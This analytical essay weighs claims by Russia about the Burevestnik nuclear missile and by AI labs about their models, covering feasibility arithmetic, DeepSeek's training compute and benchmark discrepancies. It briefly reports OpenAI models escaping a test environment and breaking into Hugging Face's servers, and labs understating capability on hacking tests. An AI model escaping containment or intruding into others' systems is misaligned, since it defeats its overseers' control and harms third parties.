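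Russia's spending on the Burevestnik is a strong sign that it really wants the missile, but not that the missile works. The Moscow Times reports that the Russian business outlet The Bell compares the Burevestnik's cost to that of the Bulava submarine-launched missile, about $10 billion. A government that only wanted to bluff could have stopped at the animation. But a failing programme costs at least as much as a successful one, and often more.

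Russia's failure to publish flight data is hard to interpret, for the reason given in the disclosure model. The data might have convinced the sceptics, but they would also have shown Western militaries how the missile flies. Russia might therefore keep the data secret even if the missile were good, as it would if the missile were bad.

People also disagree about the timing of the October 2025 announcement. Boris Bondarev, a former Russian diplomat, called it "hardly coincidental", pointing to new American sanctions on Russian oil companies and NATO's annual nuclear exercise at the same time. Podvig was reluctant to make the connection. He said programmes like this involve so many people and so much equipment that timing a test to suit a political moment is "just very difficult".

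They may both be right, because the test and the announcement were five days apart. The launch fits Podvig's account. It came the day before Washington announced the oil sanctions, so it was not a reply to them, and satellite images and navigation warnings had pointed to a coming test for months. But the date of the televised meeting did not depend on engineering or weather, and politics could have affected the Kremlin's choice in those five days. Either way, a politically convenient date has no bearing on whether the missile flew 14,000 kilometres.

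### Why AI labs overstate and understate

AI labs address several audiences, and those audiences reward different claims. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that have issued the most prominent warnings, were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) raises the question of what the labs stand to gain, and points to the share sales and the US midterm elections. Investors pay more for a company that seems to have the most powerful technology, and customers would rather buy from the leader.

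Being believed can also bring influence over policy. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use talk of an arms race with China, along with speculative dangers, to take over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to elected governments. They say this speeds up military adoption of systems that would fail established safety standards. They criticise poorly supported claims about what the systems can do as well as claims about danger.

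*Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast recorded in the summer of 2026, includes an example of a useful claim. Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, said that American labs were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He said the lead could be around 18 months if Chinese labs stopped distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, put the lead at about six months.

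The companies benefit if these figures are believed, because customers will think the American models are better and officials will think the lead is fragile and needs protecting. Chhabra also defended export controls on chips and praised the government for treating distillation as a security matter. Baker's agreement adds less support than a second opinion normally would, because OpenAI has much the same interests. Outsiders can still test part of the claim by comparing published models from both countries. But they can't observe what the lead would have been without distillation, so the 18-month figure should be treated with more caution than the six-to-nine-month one.

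Labs can also gain by making their models look weaker than they are. In the same podcast, the host, Colin Kahl, said that the US government had acted to hold back some Anthropic models and had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Once officials can delay a model because it is too good at hacking, a lab that wants to release quickly gains from a low score on a hacking test. It can get one without faking results, by trying less hard to find out what the model can do or by testing an earlier version.

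A company may have reason to call the same model extraordinary in front of investors and manageable in front of regulators. If an analyst compares the two statements and they conflict, at least one of them was written for its audience. A prospectus deserves somewhat more trust than a conference speech, because US securities law punishes companies for misleading investors.

### Why states boast or keep quiet

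States have long had similar motives. A government may boast to frighten rivals, as Nikita Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Chhabra argued for openness about military AI, saying that an adversary's knowledge of how clearly American forces can see the battlefield has "powerful deterrence value."

A state that is ahead in AI may prefer to hide its lead. Patell and Guest warn that if rivals believe the United States is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, they may be tempted to attack before that happens. This belief is dangerous even if such power is technically impossible. A private company's claims can add to the danger. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts who studied AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A lab that exaggerates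 to please investors may therefore also alarm a foreign government.

China's AI capabilities may become harder for outsiders to judge. Many of its leading labs publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test the models. Chhabra expects that Beijing may at some point object to this, because it wants control at home and might fear that people would use the models to attack Chinese systems. If the releases stopped, some people in Washington would conclude that China had pulled ahead and others that it had fallen behind. But a government worried about its own networks would stop the releases whether its labs were ahead or behind, so the halt would not show which was true.

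### Are warnings of danger just marketing?

Motives matter most in the argument about AI companies that call their own products dangerous. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a public post, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

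Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the best short case for the sceptics. He accepts that the danger may be real and that the people warning about it may be sincere, but thinks the warnings help sell the product whether or not anyone intends it. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that the warnings justify enormous investment and distract from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press, pointing out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. It is plausible that danger can be good advertising, since Anthropic ran a commercial in July 2026 that hinted AI could kill everyone, according to Landymore (2026) in *New Anthropic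 Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

Another version of the charge is that the companies want rules only they can afford to follow. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reads Amodei's call for a slowdown as a way to protect Anthropic's position.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all of these stories clearly false. He notes that Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. To show that people with nothing to sell are also worried, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He also lists employees who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024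 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions as well.

This is good evidence that the fear is sincere. Someone inventing a danger to sell a product would hardly start years before having the product, and Kokotajlo's refusal is a costly signal of the kind Fearon described. Alexander sometimes overreaches, as when he counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, among experts with no tie to a large AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to warn people. Sincerity also does not remove the commercial benefit. People who thought early that AI would be immensely powerful were more likely to found AI companies, so someone like Amodei now has both sincere and self-interested reasons to say so.

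The companies' replies vary in strength. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes compulsory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Amodei also promised substantial money for the campaign, to "signal our seriousness". He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" about job losses. In August, he responded to the charge that regulation would concentrate power in a few companies by saying that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a constraint on companies and a protection for everyone else.

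The pause is the most persuasive of these, provided that it lasted long enough to set OpenAI back. A company loses ground to its competitors when it delays, and one that only wanted publicity could have issued a statement instead. Outsiders would need to know how long the pause lasted, which models it covered and whether OpenAI had some other reason to stop. Asking for a law requires less sacrifice, since the law may never pass, and a large lab could cope with compulsory testing more easily than a small one. Campaign donations do cost money, but not much for a company that may soon be worth a trillion dollars.

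A warning is better evidence when it conflicts with the lab's business interests. A promotional warning should fade when it starts to frighten customers away, or once the shares are sold, while a sincere one should continue. A lab that means what it says should also support a rule that hurts it more than its rivals, and publish findings that make it look careless as well as powerful. OpenAI's account of how its models escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a mixed case. It was embarrassing because OpenAI had failed to contain its own models, but it also advertised how well they could hack.

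A sincere warning can still be wrong about what the technology can do. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Whether a swarm could do this depends on computers, networks and the people defending them, and engineers can study those without knowing his motives or whether he believes the warning.

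## Testing whether the claim is physically and economically possible

Whether a reactor can keep a missile of a certain size in the air does not depend on what the Kremlin gains from saying so. An analyst can work out what a claim would require in energy, weight, chips or money, and then assess whether the claimant could have met those requirements.

### How a reactor can drive a missile

In an ordinary turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot air expands through a turbine and out of a nozzle. The turbine drives the compressor, and the energy left over produces thrust. A reactor can replace the burning fuel, since the air only has to be heated.

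Engineers can get the heat into the air in two ways. In a direct cycle, the air flows through narrow channels in the hot nuclear fuel. In an indirect cycle, a liquid metal, a molten salt or a gas carries heat from a sealed reactor core to a heat exchanger, which warms the air. This keeps the air away from the fuel, but the coolant, pumps and heat exchanger add weight. The direct cycle is lighter and simpler, and it produces radioactive exhaust that outsiders can look for.

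*Burevestnik*, a Hertie School brief (Lemmer 2022), suggested that Russia might use the indirect cycle, partly because it would allow a more compact reactor. Hecla and Kemp think the direct cycle is much more likely because of the weight, though they cannot exclude the indirect cycle. In their design, the air passes through channels 3 to 5 millimetres wide and comes out at between 900 and 1,300 degrees Celsius.

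### What Project Pluto showed

In the 1960s, American engineers settled the basic question of whether a nuclear reactor could power a missile engine. Their programme, Project Pluto, aimed to build a nuclear ramjet for a missile that would fly at about three times the speed of sound. At that speed, the missile's motion compresses the incoming air, so the engine needs no compressor.

A fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site (2023), where the tests took place, describes how engineers simulated supersonic flight on the ground. They stored a million pounds of compressed air in 25 miles of oil-well pipe, heated it by forcing it over 14 million steel balls, and blew about a ton of the air through the reactor every second. The first reactor, Tory II-A, ran for a few seconds in May 1961. In May 1964 its successor, Tory II-C, ran at full power for five minutes and produced 513 megawatts,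 equivalent to more than 35,000 pounds of thrust. That is about 45 times what the Burevestnik needs to cruise, by Hecla and Kemp's estimate.

The government cancelled Pluto on 1 July 1964, less than two months after a successful engine test, having spent $260 million. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964), the House Appropriations Committee used the test as an argument for cutting the money. The committee saw no reason to continue once the engine had been shown to work, since no military system needed it. The Air Force already had ballistic missiles that could do the same job, and some officers worried about what Pluto would do to allied countries on the way to its target. According to the fact sheet, it would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate people along its flight path".

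Pluto proved that a reactor can heat air fast enough to drive a missile. But Tory II-C never flew, and the missile planned around it would have weighed 70 to 90 tonnes, more than twenty times as much as the Burevestnik. Russia had to make a reactor drive a much smaller and slower missile.

### Would a reactor fit?

Hecla and Kemp's calculations all but rule out a Russian revival of the Pluto ramjet, which many people assumed in 2018, as NPR recalls. A ramjet works badly below the speed of sound, where this missile flies, and would need a reactor of more than 50 megawatts to keep the missile in the air. To fit in the available space, that reactor would have to produce three to five times as much heat per cubic centimetre as any known air-cooled reactor. A turbojet, which has a compressor, needs only about 4.3 megawatts at cruising speed.

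The analyst Pavel Luzin went much further in September 2024, arguing that no engine of this kind was possible. He wrote in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Launch Site of Russia's Mythical Nuclear-Powered 'Burevestnik' Cruise Missile Allegedly Found* that a reactor with enough thrust for a cruise missile would weigh many tons and be as big as a rail car. One of his comparisons was the Buk, a Soviet satellite reactor that weighed over a ton and produced just 100 kilowatts of heat.

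A reactor's mass does not rise in proportion to its power, so the ratio's result of more than 40 tonnes for 4.3 megawatts does not hold. A core needs a minimum amount of uranium to sustain a chain reaction, even at very low power. Beyond that, its power depends largely on how hot the materials can get and how fast the core can shed heat. Fast-moving air cools the reactor in a jet engine, but a satellite has no air to cool its reactor. Tory II-C had already produced 513 megawatts from a reactor 1.4 metres across and 2.6 metres long, much smaller than a rail car. Luzin's figure for the thrust of a cruise missile is close to Hecla and Kemp's, so they disagree almost entirely about the reactor.

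Cheryl Rofer, a retired Los Alamos chemist, replied to Luzin within days in *More On Burevestnik*, on Lawyers, Guns & Money. She shared some of his doubts, but her main doubt was better founded than his. A reactor core that is too small cannot sustain a chain reaction, and holes for air make the problem worse. The American reactors she knew from the Rover space-rocket programme were about four feet across, and the missile in the Russian pictures looked much thinner. She still would not call the engine impossible, because she was not an engineer and engineers' creative solutions had impressed her before.

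Hecla and Kemp found that the uranium and beryllium oxide fuel of the 1960s would not work in a missile the size of Burevestnik, because with ordinary highly enriched uranium the core would have to be more than 70 centimetres across. Uranium nitride embedded in silicon carbide would work, in a core weighing less than 500 kilograms. They allow about 1,090 kilograms for the reactor and its shielding, based on the share of total weight that fuel and engine make up in other long-range cruise missiles.

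The reactor they use for their detailed calculations would not fit the fuselage dimensions they give. It is 70 centimetres across, including the layer that reflects neutrons back into the core. They measured the fuselage as about 85 centimetres wide, but they list its height as only 56. Either the missile bulges around the reactor or the real reactor is smaller. They present the design as a plausible example and not a reconstruction, so the mismatch does not invalidate it, but nobody has built this reactor and shown that it fits.

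Money is not much of an obstacle for a large state. Pluto's $260 million would be between two and three billion dollars today, and PISM noted in 2019 that Rosatom's budget had grown by around 30% in real terms since 2010.

### Fourteen thousand kilometres on kerosene

Gerasimov said the October 2025 flight covered 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, which is enough information for a rough test of whether an ordinary engine could have powered it. His figures imply an average speed of 259 metres a second, close to Hecla and Kemp's estimate from the 2018 film, so they are at least consistent with Russia's own footage.

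In steady, level flight, an engine's thrust equals the drag of the air. Hecla and Kemp estimate the cruising thrust at 3.45 kilonewtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 350 kilograms. The energy needed is force times distance:

3,450 newtons × 14,000,000 metres ≈ 48 billion joules (48 gigajoules)

That is 0.9 megawatts of useful power over 15 hours. Jet engines waste most of their heat. If a quarter of it pushes the missile, the fuel would have to supply 193 gigajoules. A kilogram of kerosene contains about 43 megajoules, so the flight would take about 4.5 tonnes of it. That is more than the weight of the entire missile, which Hecla and Kemp put at about 3.3 tonnes.

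Their estimates are uncertain by 25 to 30%, but the result holds across the range, since a lighter missile also needs less thrust.

| Estimate | Thrust | Kerosene for 14,000 km | Weight of the whole missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5 kN | 3.2 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes |
| Central | 3.45 kN | 4.5 tonnes | 3.3 tonnes |
| High | 4.4 kN | 5.8 tonnes | 4.1 tonnes |

This calculation overstates the kerosene needed, because a missile gets lighter as it burns fuel and, if it also climbs into thinner air, needs less and less thrust. The central estimate calls for fuel equal to 1.34 times the missile's launch weight. If thrust falls in proportion to weight, the requirement drops to 1 − e^(−1.34), or 74% of launch weight. That is still far too much, since the fuel and engine together make up at most about 40% of the weight of long-range cruise missiles that burn ordinary fuel.

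A second check is to calculate how far the missile would fly if it carried kerosene in place of the 1,090 kilograms set aside for the reactor. At constant thrust, the answer is about 3,400 kilometres. According to Lemmer, the American Tomahawk flies up to 2,500 kilometres, so the method gives sensible answers for ordinary missiles. The claimed 14,000 kilometres is about four times the range this missile could reach on kerosene.

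Ordinary fuel can take a cruise missile between continents if the missile is big enough. The American Snark, which served from 1959 to 1961, did it with a turbojet, but it weighed almost 22 tonnes. A reactor running at 4.3 megawatts for 15 hours would split only about three grams of uranium, but the rest of the core's weight is needed to sustain the chain reaction and remove the heat.

If the missile really covered 14,000 kilometres, a reactor almost certainly powered it. Russia could in principle have built a special version that carried conventional fuel in place of the warhead and the reactor. That version would come closer to 14,000 kilometres, but it would have to be almost entirely fuel. Evidence that the reactor worked would be weaker support for the claimed distance, because a missile could fly on its reactor for an hour and then crash.

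Whether the missile's range is effectively "unlimited" depends on how long it can keep flying. Hecla and Kemp think heat and radiation would wear it out after tens to hundreds of hours. At the speed Gerasimov's figures imply, it would reach the far side of the Earth in about 21 hours. Its range would therefore have no practical limit if it lasted hundreds of hours, but if it lasted only tens, it might reach any target with little time left to circle and wait.

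### Did DeepSeek have enough computing power?

The same kind of test works on AI, because outsiders can estimate how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it described as comparable to the leading American ones. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took only 2.788 million chip-hours, worth $5.576 million. Many people found this hard to believe, and the figure helped set off a fall in technology shares the following month.

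DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone could test how good the model was. Nobody outside DeepSeek could see the training, but the technical report contains enough numbers to check whether the claims about it are plausible.

V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts": for each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses only the 37 billion weights most relevant to it. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token. The model needs two to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and four more to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. So the main stage of training needed about

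6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek says this stage took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 that the company made to comply with American export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the hardware, explains that the H800 has slower links between chips and is worse at very high-precision arithmetic, which this kind of training does not need. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the chips could have done

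2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek would then have used about 35% of its chips' theoretical computing capacity. No lab gets close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model, trained on H100s in 2024, so 35% is believable and not especially good.

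DeepSeek also did most of its matrix arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chips' speed. It used only about 17% of that higher peak speed. This makes the claim easier to believe, since it allows for more inefficiency.

DeepSeek also reports using 2,048 chips, which would take about 54 days to complete 2.664 million chip-hours. That is consistent with its statement that the main stage took less than two months.

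This test would have caught an extreme lie but not a moderate one. Even if every chip had run nonstop at its full 8-bit speed, the operations would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so any lower figure would have been impossible. But if DeepSeek had really used five million chip-hours, the chips would have averaged about 18% of their 16-bit peak, which is poor but possible. The number of tokens also comes from DeepSeek, so the check partly compares one of its statements with another.

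The test can also produce a false alarm. A sceptic who overlooked that the model uses only some of its experts for each token, and multiplied by all 671 billion weights, would find that DeepSeek had used more than 600% of its chips' 16-bit capacity, and might accuse the company of lying. Luzin made a similar mistake about the Burevestnik by judging a jet engine by the standards of a satellite reactor. In both cases the arithmetic rules out one design, but the claimant may have used another.

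### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not by adding up what it spent. Of that total, $5.328 million is for the main stage of training, $238,000 is for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 is for the final stage, in which developers train the model to follow instructions and give useful answers.

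According to the technical report, the total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. Buying 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, assuming $30,000 each. DeepSeek also improved V3's reasoning using one of its R1 models, which work through problems step by step, and $10,000 could not also have paid for creating that model.

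Many news reports in January 2025 nevertheless presented the figure as what DeepSeek had spent to build its AI, and compared it with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies were spending. Research papers made similar comparisons. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares "approximately $5–6M" for DeepSeek with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also attributes the DeepSeek figure to an updated model from March 2025, although DeepSeek had published the figure three months earlier for the original model. Readers need to know what each figure covers before comparing them, because the cost of one successful training run will look small beside the cost of a whole project.

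In September 2025 DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on its reasoning model, R1. The supplementary material put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. Training used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours on an experimental version called R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1 itself, or roughly 142,000 chip-hours. Preparing training data took another 5,000, for a total of 147,000.

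Some headlines then said that R1 had cost $294,000. This repeated the earlier mistake in a more extreme form, because R1 was built on the $5.6 million model. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used older Nvidia A100 chips for preparatory experiments, a kind of spending that the headline figures omit. Peer review helped because the referees could question the method and ask for detail, but they could not inspect DeepSeek's computers or accounts.

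DeepSeek's narrow claim that V3's final training run used about 2.8 million chip-hours is quite likely true. DeepSeek never claimed that a newcomer could have built V3 from nothing for under $6 million, and the arithmetic doesn't support that broader claim.

### Possible does not mean done

A feasibility test can show that a claim is false, but not that it is true. A nuclear-powered flight was as physically possible in 2017 as in 2025, yet if the American leaks are right, Putin's missile crashed in 2017 without its reactor ever starting. An analyst who had Hecla and Kemp's study on the day of Putin's speech would have found his claim plausible, but would probably still have been wrong to accept it.

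People easily mistake a possible design for the actual one, especially when a study is this detailed. Rofer complained in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Possible Design for Burevestnik* (2026) that she had seen others call it "the Burevestnik design", as if the MIT researchers had obtained the blueprints. She accepted that a turbojet made the missile more plausible than a ramjet had, but she wanted photographs and much more information about the tests before considering the matter settled. In Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025), Chris Spedding, a technology risk researcher who has written a study of the missile, suspected that the Russians had solved the reactor design, the main technical barrier, "if we are to take [them] at their word".

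The calculation is still useful because it shows that such a missile could exist, so anyone who rejected Gerasimov's account as impossible now needs a different reason.

### Why "impossible" is a weaker objection in AI

Flight has known limits. For example, the energy in a kilogram of kerosene is fixed, and an engineer can look it up. AI has a few limits of this sort, such as the peak speed of a chip, and the DeepSeek check relies on them. But nobody can look up how much compute a model needs to prove a theorem or break into a network. Experts who call an AI claim impossible are usually judging by what past models could do, which has been a poor guide to what later models can do.

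Mathematics is the clearest example. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had been more optimistic than most, and had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

In October, OpenAI released AI-generated methods for multiplying whole numbers. The best method known before then took a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n* for numbers with *n* digits. The mathematician David Harvey, who had helped to find that method, noted that experts widely believed nobody could do better. The new methods do very slightly better, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem,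 a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Proof-checking software confirmed the counterexample.

An analyst who dismissed a lab's claim to such a result in September, because they believed AI could not do research mathematics at this level, would have been badly wrong by December. The belief about multiplication was a well-informed guess that nobody had proved, although it had looked like a law of nature.

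Some limits have been proved. In November, OpenAI worked out the minimum number of operations for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, in the standard model of how computers carry it out. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) puts the minimum at about *n* times the square root of log *n* for a signal of *n* samples. A lab that claimed to need fewer operations within the same model would be mistaken, however good its AI was.

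The distinction between what is impossible and what nobody yet knows how to do is especially important for claims about codebreaking. Suppose a government says that its AI can read messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. If the sender kept the key secret and used it properly, the claim is false, because the encrypted text fits every possible message of that length equally well and an AI has no way to tell which one was sent. Most of the encryption that protects the internet has no such guarantee. It depends on mathematical problems that have no known fast solution, but nobody has proved that a fast solution is impossible, so a claim to have broken it might be true.

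## Checking how the claimant's earlier claims turned out

Physics could not rule out the Burevestnik, and it rules out few AI claims. An analyst can also check whether the claimant's earlier claims turned out to be true. The share of similar past claims that did is called the base rate. If eight of a company's ten announced products worked as claimed, 80% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the eleventh will too.

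It is hard to decide which past claims are similar enough to compare. In March 2018 an analyst could have compared the Burevestnik with earlier attempts at nuclear-powered flight. The United States and the Soviet Union had each flown a bomber with a working reactor on board, but ordinary engines powered both aircraft, and Pluto, the American nuclear ramjet, never flew. The base rate for reactor-powered flight was therefore zero. The analyst could also have looked at the strategic missiles Moscow had previously announced, most of which entered service sooner or later. That record was a fair guide to whether Russia had a real programme, but the history of nuclear aircraft was a better guide to whether a reactor had powered a missile in flight in 2017.

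### The six weapons of 2018

Putin presented six weapons in the speech, and their later history is the obvious record to check.

| Weapon | What Putin said in March 2018 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft | On trial duty since December 2017; flies at ten times the speed of sound; beats all defences | Used in Ukraine since 2022; Ukraine has shot some down |
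| Avangard, a glider that a ballistic missile carries up | Tests finished, production begun; can evade any defence | In service in small numbers since December 2019; never used in war |
| Peresvet, a laser | Already with the troops | With missile units; effect unknown |
| Sarmat, a heavy ballistic missile | In active testing; almost no limit on range | Years late after failed tests; first regiment promised for the end of 2026 |
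| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone | Power unit tested; work on the weapon can begin | Still in testing |
| Burevestnik | Flew on its reactor; work on the weapon can begin | Still in testing |

All six programmes in Putin's speech were real, and he was fairly reliable about how far along each one was. Russia has fielded only the three weapons he described as finished or nearly so, and the two he said it could now begin developing are still unfinished.

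The promised dates have proved much less reliable. The Kremlin originally promised the Sarmat for 2020, according to Kyiv Post's *Putin Claims Successful Test of 'Doomsday' Sarmat Missile After Years of Failures*. In early 2024 Putin said the forces had received the first production missiles. A Sarmat exploded in its silo that September, and in October 2025 Putin admitted that the missile was still not on duty. UNITED24 Media's *Putin promises nuclear-capable Sarmat deployment for seventh time after latest test* counts seven promises to deploy it and mentions another explosion in 2025. Both outlets are Ukrainian and have reason to emphasize Russian failures, but the promises are public.

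The latest promise followed a launch on 12 May 2026, which *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) calls the Sarmat's second successful test. The commander of the missile forces then told Putin that the first regiment would be ready at Uzhur, in Siberia, by the end of the year (The Moscow Times, 2026). If Russia meets that date, the Sarmat will be six years late. Sources also disagree about the launch site. TWZ's *Russia plans to deploy Sarmat ICBM operationally later this year* gives it as Plesetsk, in the north, while the analysts Liang cites worked out from Russian safety notices that it was probably the Yasny base, near Kazakhstan.

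Performance is the hardest to judge, because only the Kinzhal has been used against an enemy. In May 2023 Ukraine shot one down over Kyiv with an American Patriot system, and the Pentagon confirmed it. The interception refuted the claim that the missile could beat all defences, but it did not show that the Kinzhal was a bad weapon. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Russia had modified its ballistic missiles, including the Kinzhal, and that Ukraine was intercepting far fewer of them.

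For the other weapons, outsiders have mostly seen hardware. Russia showed the Avangard in November 2019 to American inspectors under the New START arms treaty, who could confirm that it existed but not how it flies. Gerasimov said in 2019 that the Peresvet was meant to conceal the movements of mobile missiles, presumably by dazzling satellites, but there is no public evidence that it has done so. Putin announced in October 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the Poseidon's reactor had then driven it "for a certain duration", in the translation that Liang and Karamitsu quote, which doesn't specify how long the reactor ran.

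So the next time Moscow announces a weapon, an analyst should believe that the programme exists, add several years to any date given, and treat the word "invincible" as advertising. Six weapons from one speech are a small sample, though, and Putin chose which ones to mention, so he may have left out programmes that were making no progress.

### When outsiders rerun an AI developer's test

AI developers publish test scores far more often than Russia announces missiles, and outsiders can often repeat the tests once a model is on sale. The two best-known cases are from the winter and spring of 2024–25, though the models involved are long obsolete.

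In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which no other model had passed 2%. It said that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it let the model do much more computation on each problem than usual. Its chart also showed a lower score. In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, the research organisation Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the model and got about 10%, close to that lower score. Many people concluded that OpenAI had lied, although it had shown both scores in December.

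Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute, better supporting software or a different selection of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 to 290 problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version of o3 on its own benchmark, said that OpenAI had since released a different model. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and answers, which was another reason for suspicion. It had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was keeping some problems back as a check.

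In August 2025 Epoch measured about 25% for OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5. OpenAI's figure was therefore a good forecast of what people could buy in August, although it had misled them about the product available in April. Models now score 94%, according to Todd, so neither the 25% nor the 10% shows what AI can do in mathematics today.

Meta's case is less excusable. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version. LMArena said Meta had not done what it expected of developers. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd.

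*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on the site before the release. Publishing only the best score from many versions can inflate the result, even without any tuning. Suppose all 27 are equally good, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The best score will then be about 20 points too high on average.

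Scores also depend on the prompt. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, gave the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model three mathematics tests using a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The prompt mainly told the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). If test questions have leaked onto the internet, a model may also have seen the answers in training, and its score would then partly measure memory. In any of these cases, a developer can publish an accurate number and still give readers the wrong idea.

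### What CAISI found when it tested Chinese models

A rival government can run Chinese models that have public weights on its own computers and test them. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has been doing this since 2025. Its first evaluation, in September of that year, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovCon Exec's *NIST Review*. The evaluation found that the DeepSeek models were behind.

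In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the scores alongside those of older models. One of the tests was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real faults in published software. The models' developers had announced their own scores on this test.

| Model | Country | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
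| GPT-5 | US | 74.9 | 63.0 | −11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 72.5 | 66.7 | −5.8 |
| gpt-oss | US | 62.4 | 42.6 | −19.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 71.3 | 56.2 | −15.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 66.0 | 54.8 | −11.2 |

A developer's record is only meaningful when compared with other developers' records on the same test. Every model scored lower when CAISI tested it, by an average of about 13 points for both countries, so Kimi's 15-point drop does not by itself show that Moonshot exaggerated. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, probably because it uses different instructions and supporting software and sets a different limit on how much text a model may process.

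CAISI (2026) compared the developer's figures with its own more directly when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it was running the model properly. It then ran nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance. The model was about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's.

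| Test (% solved, CAISI's figures) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
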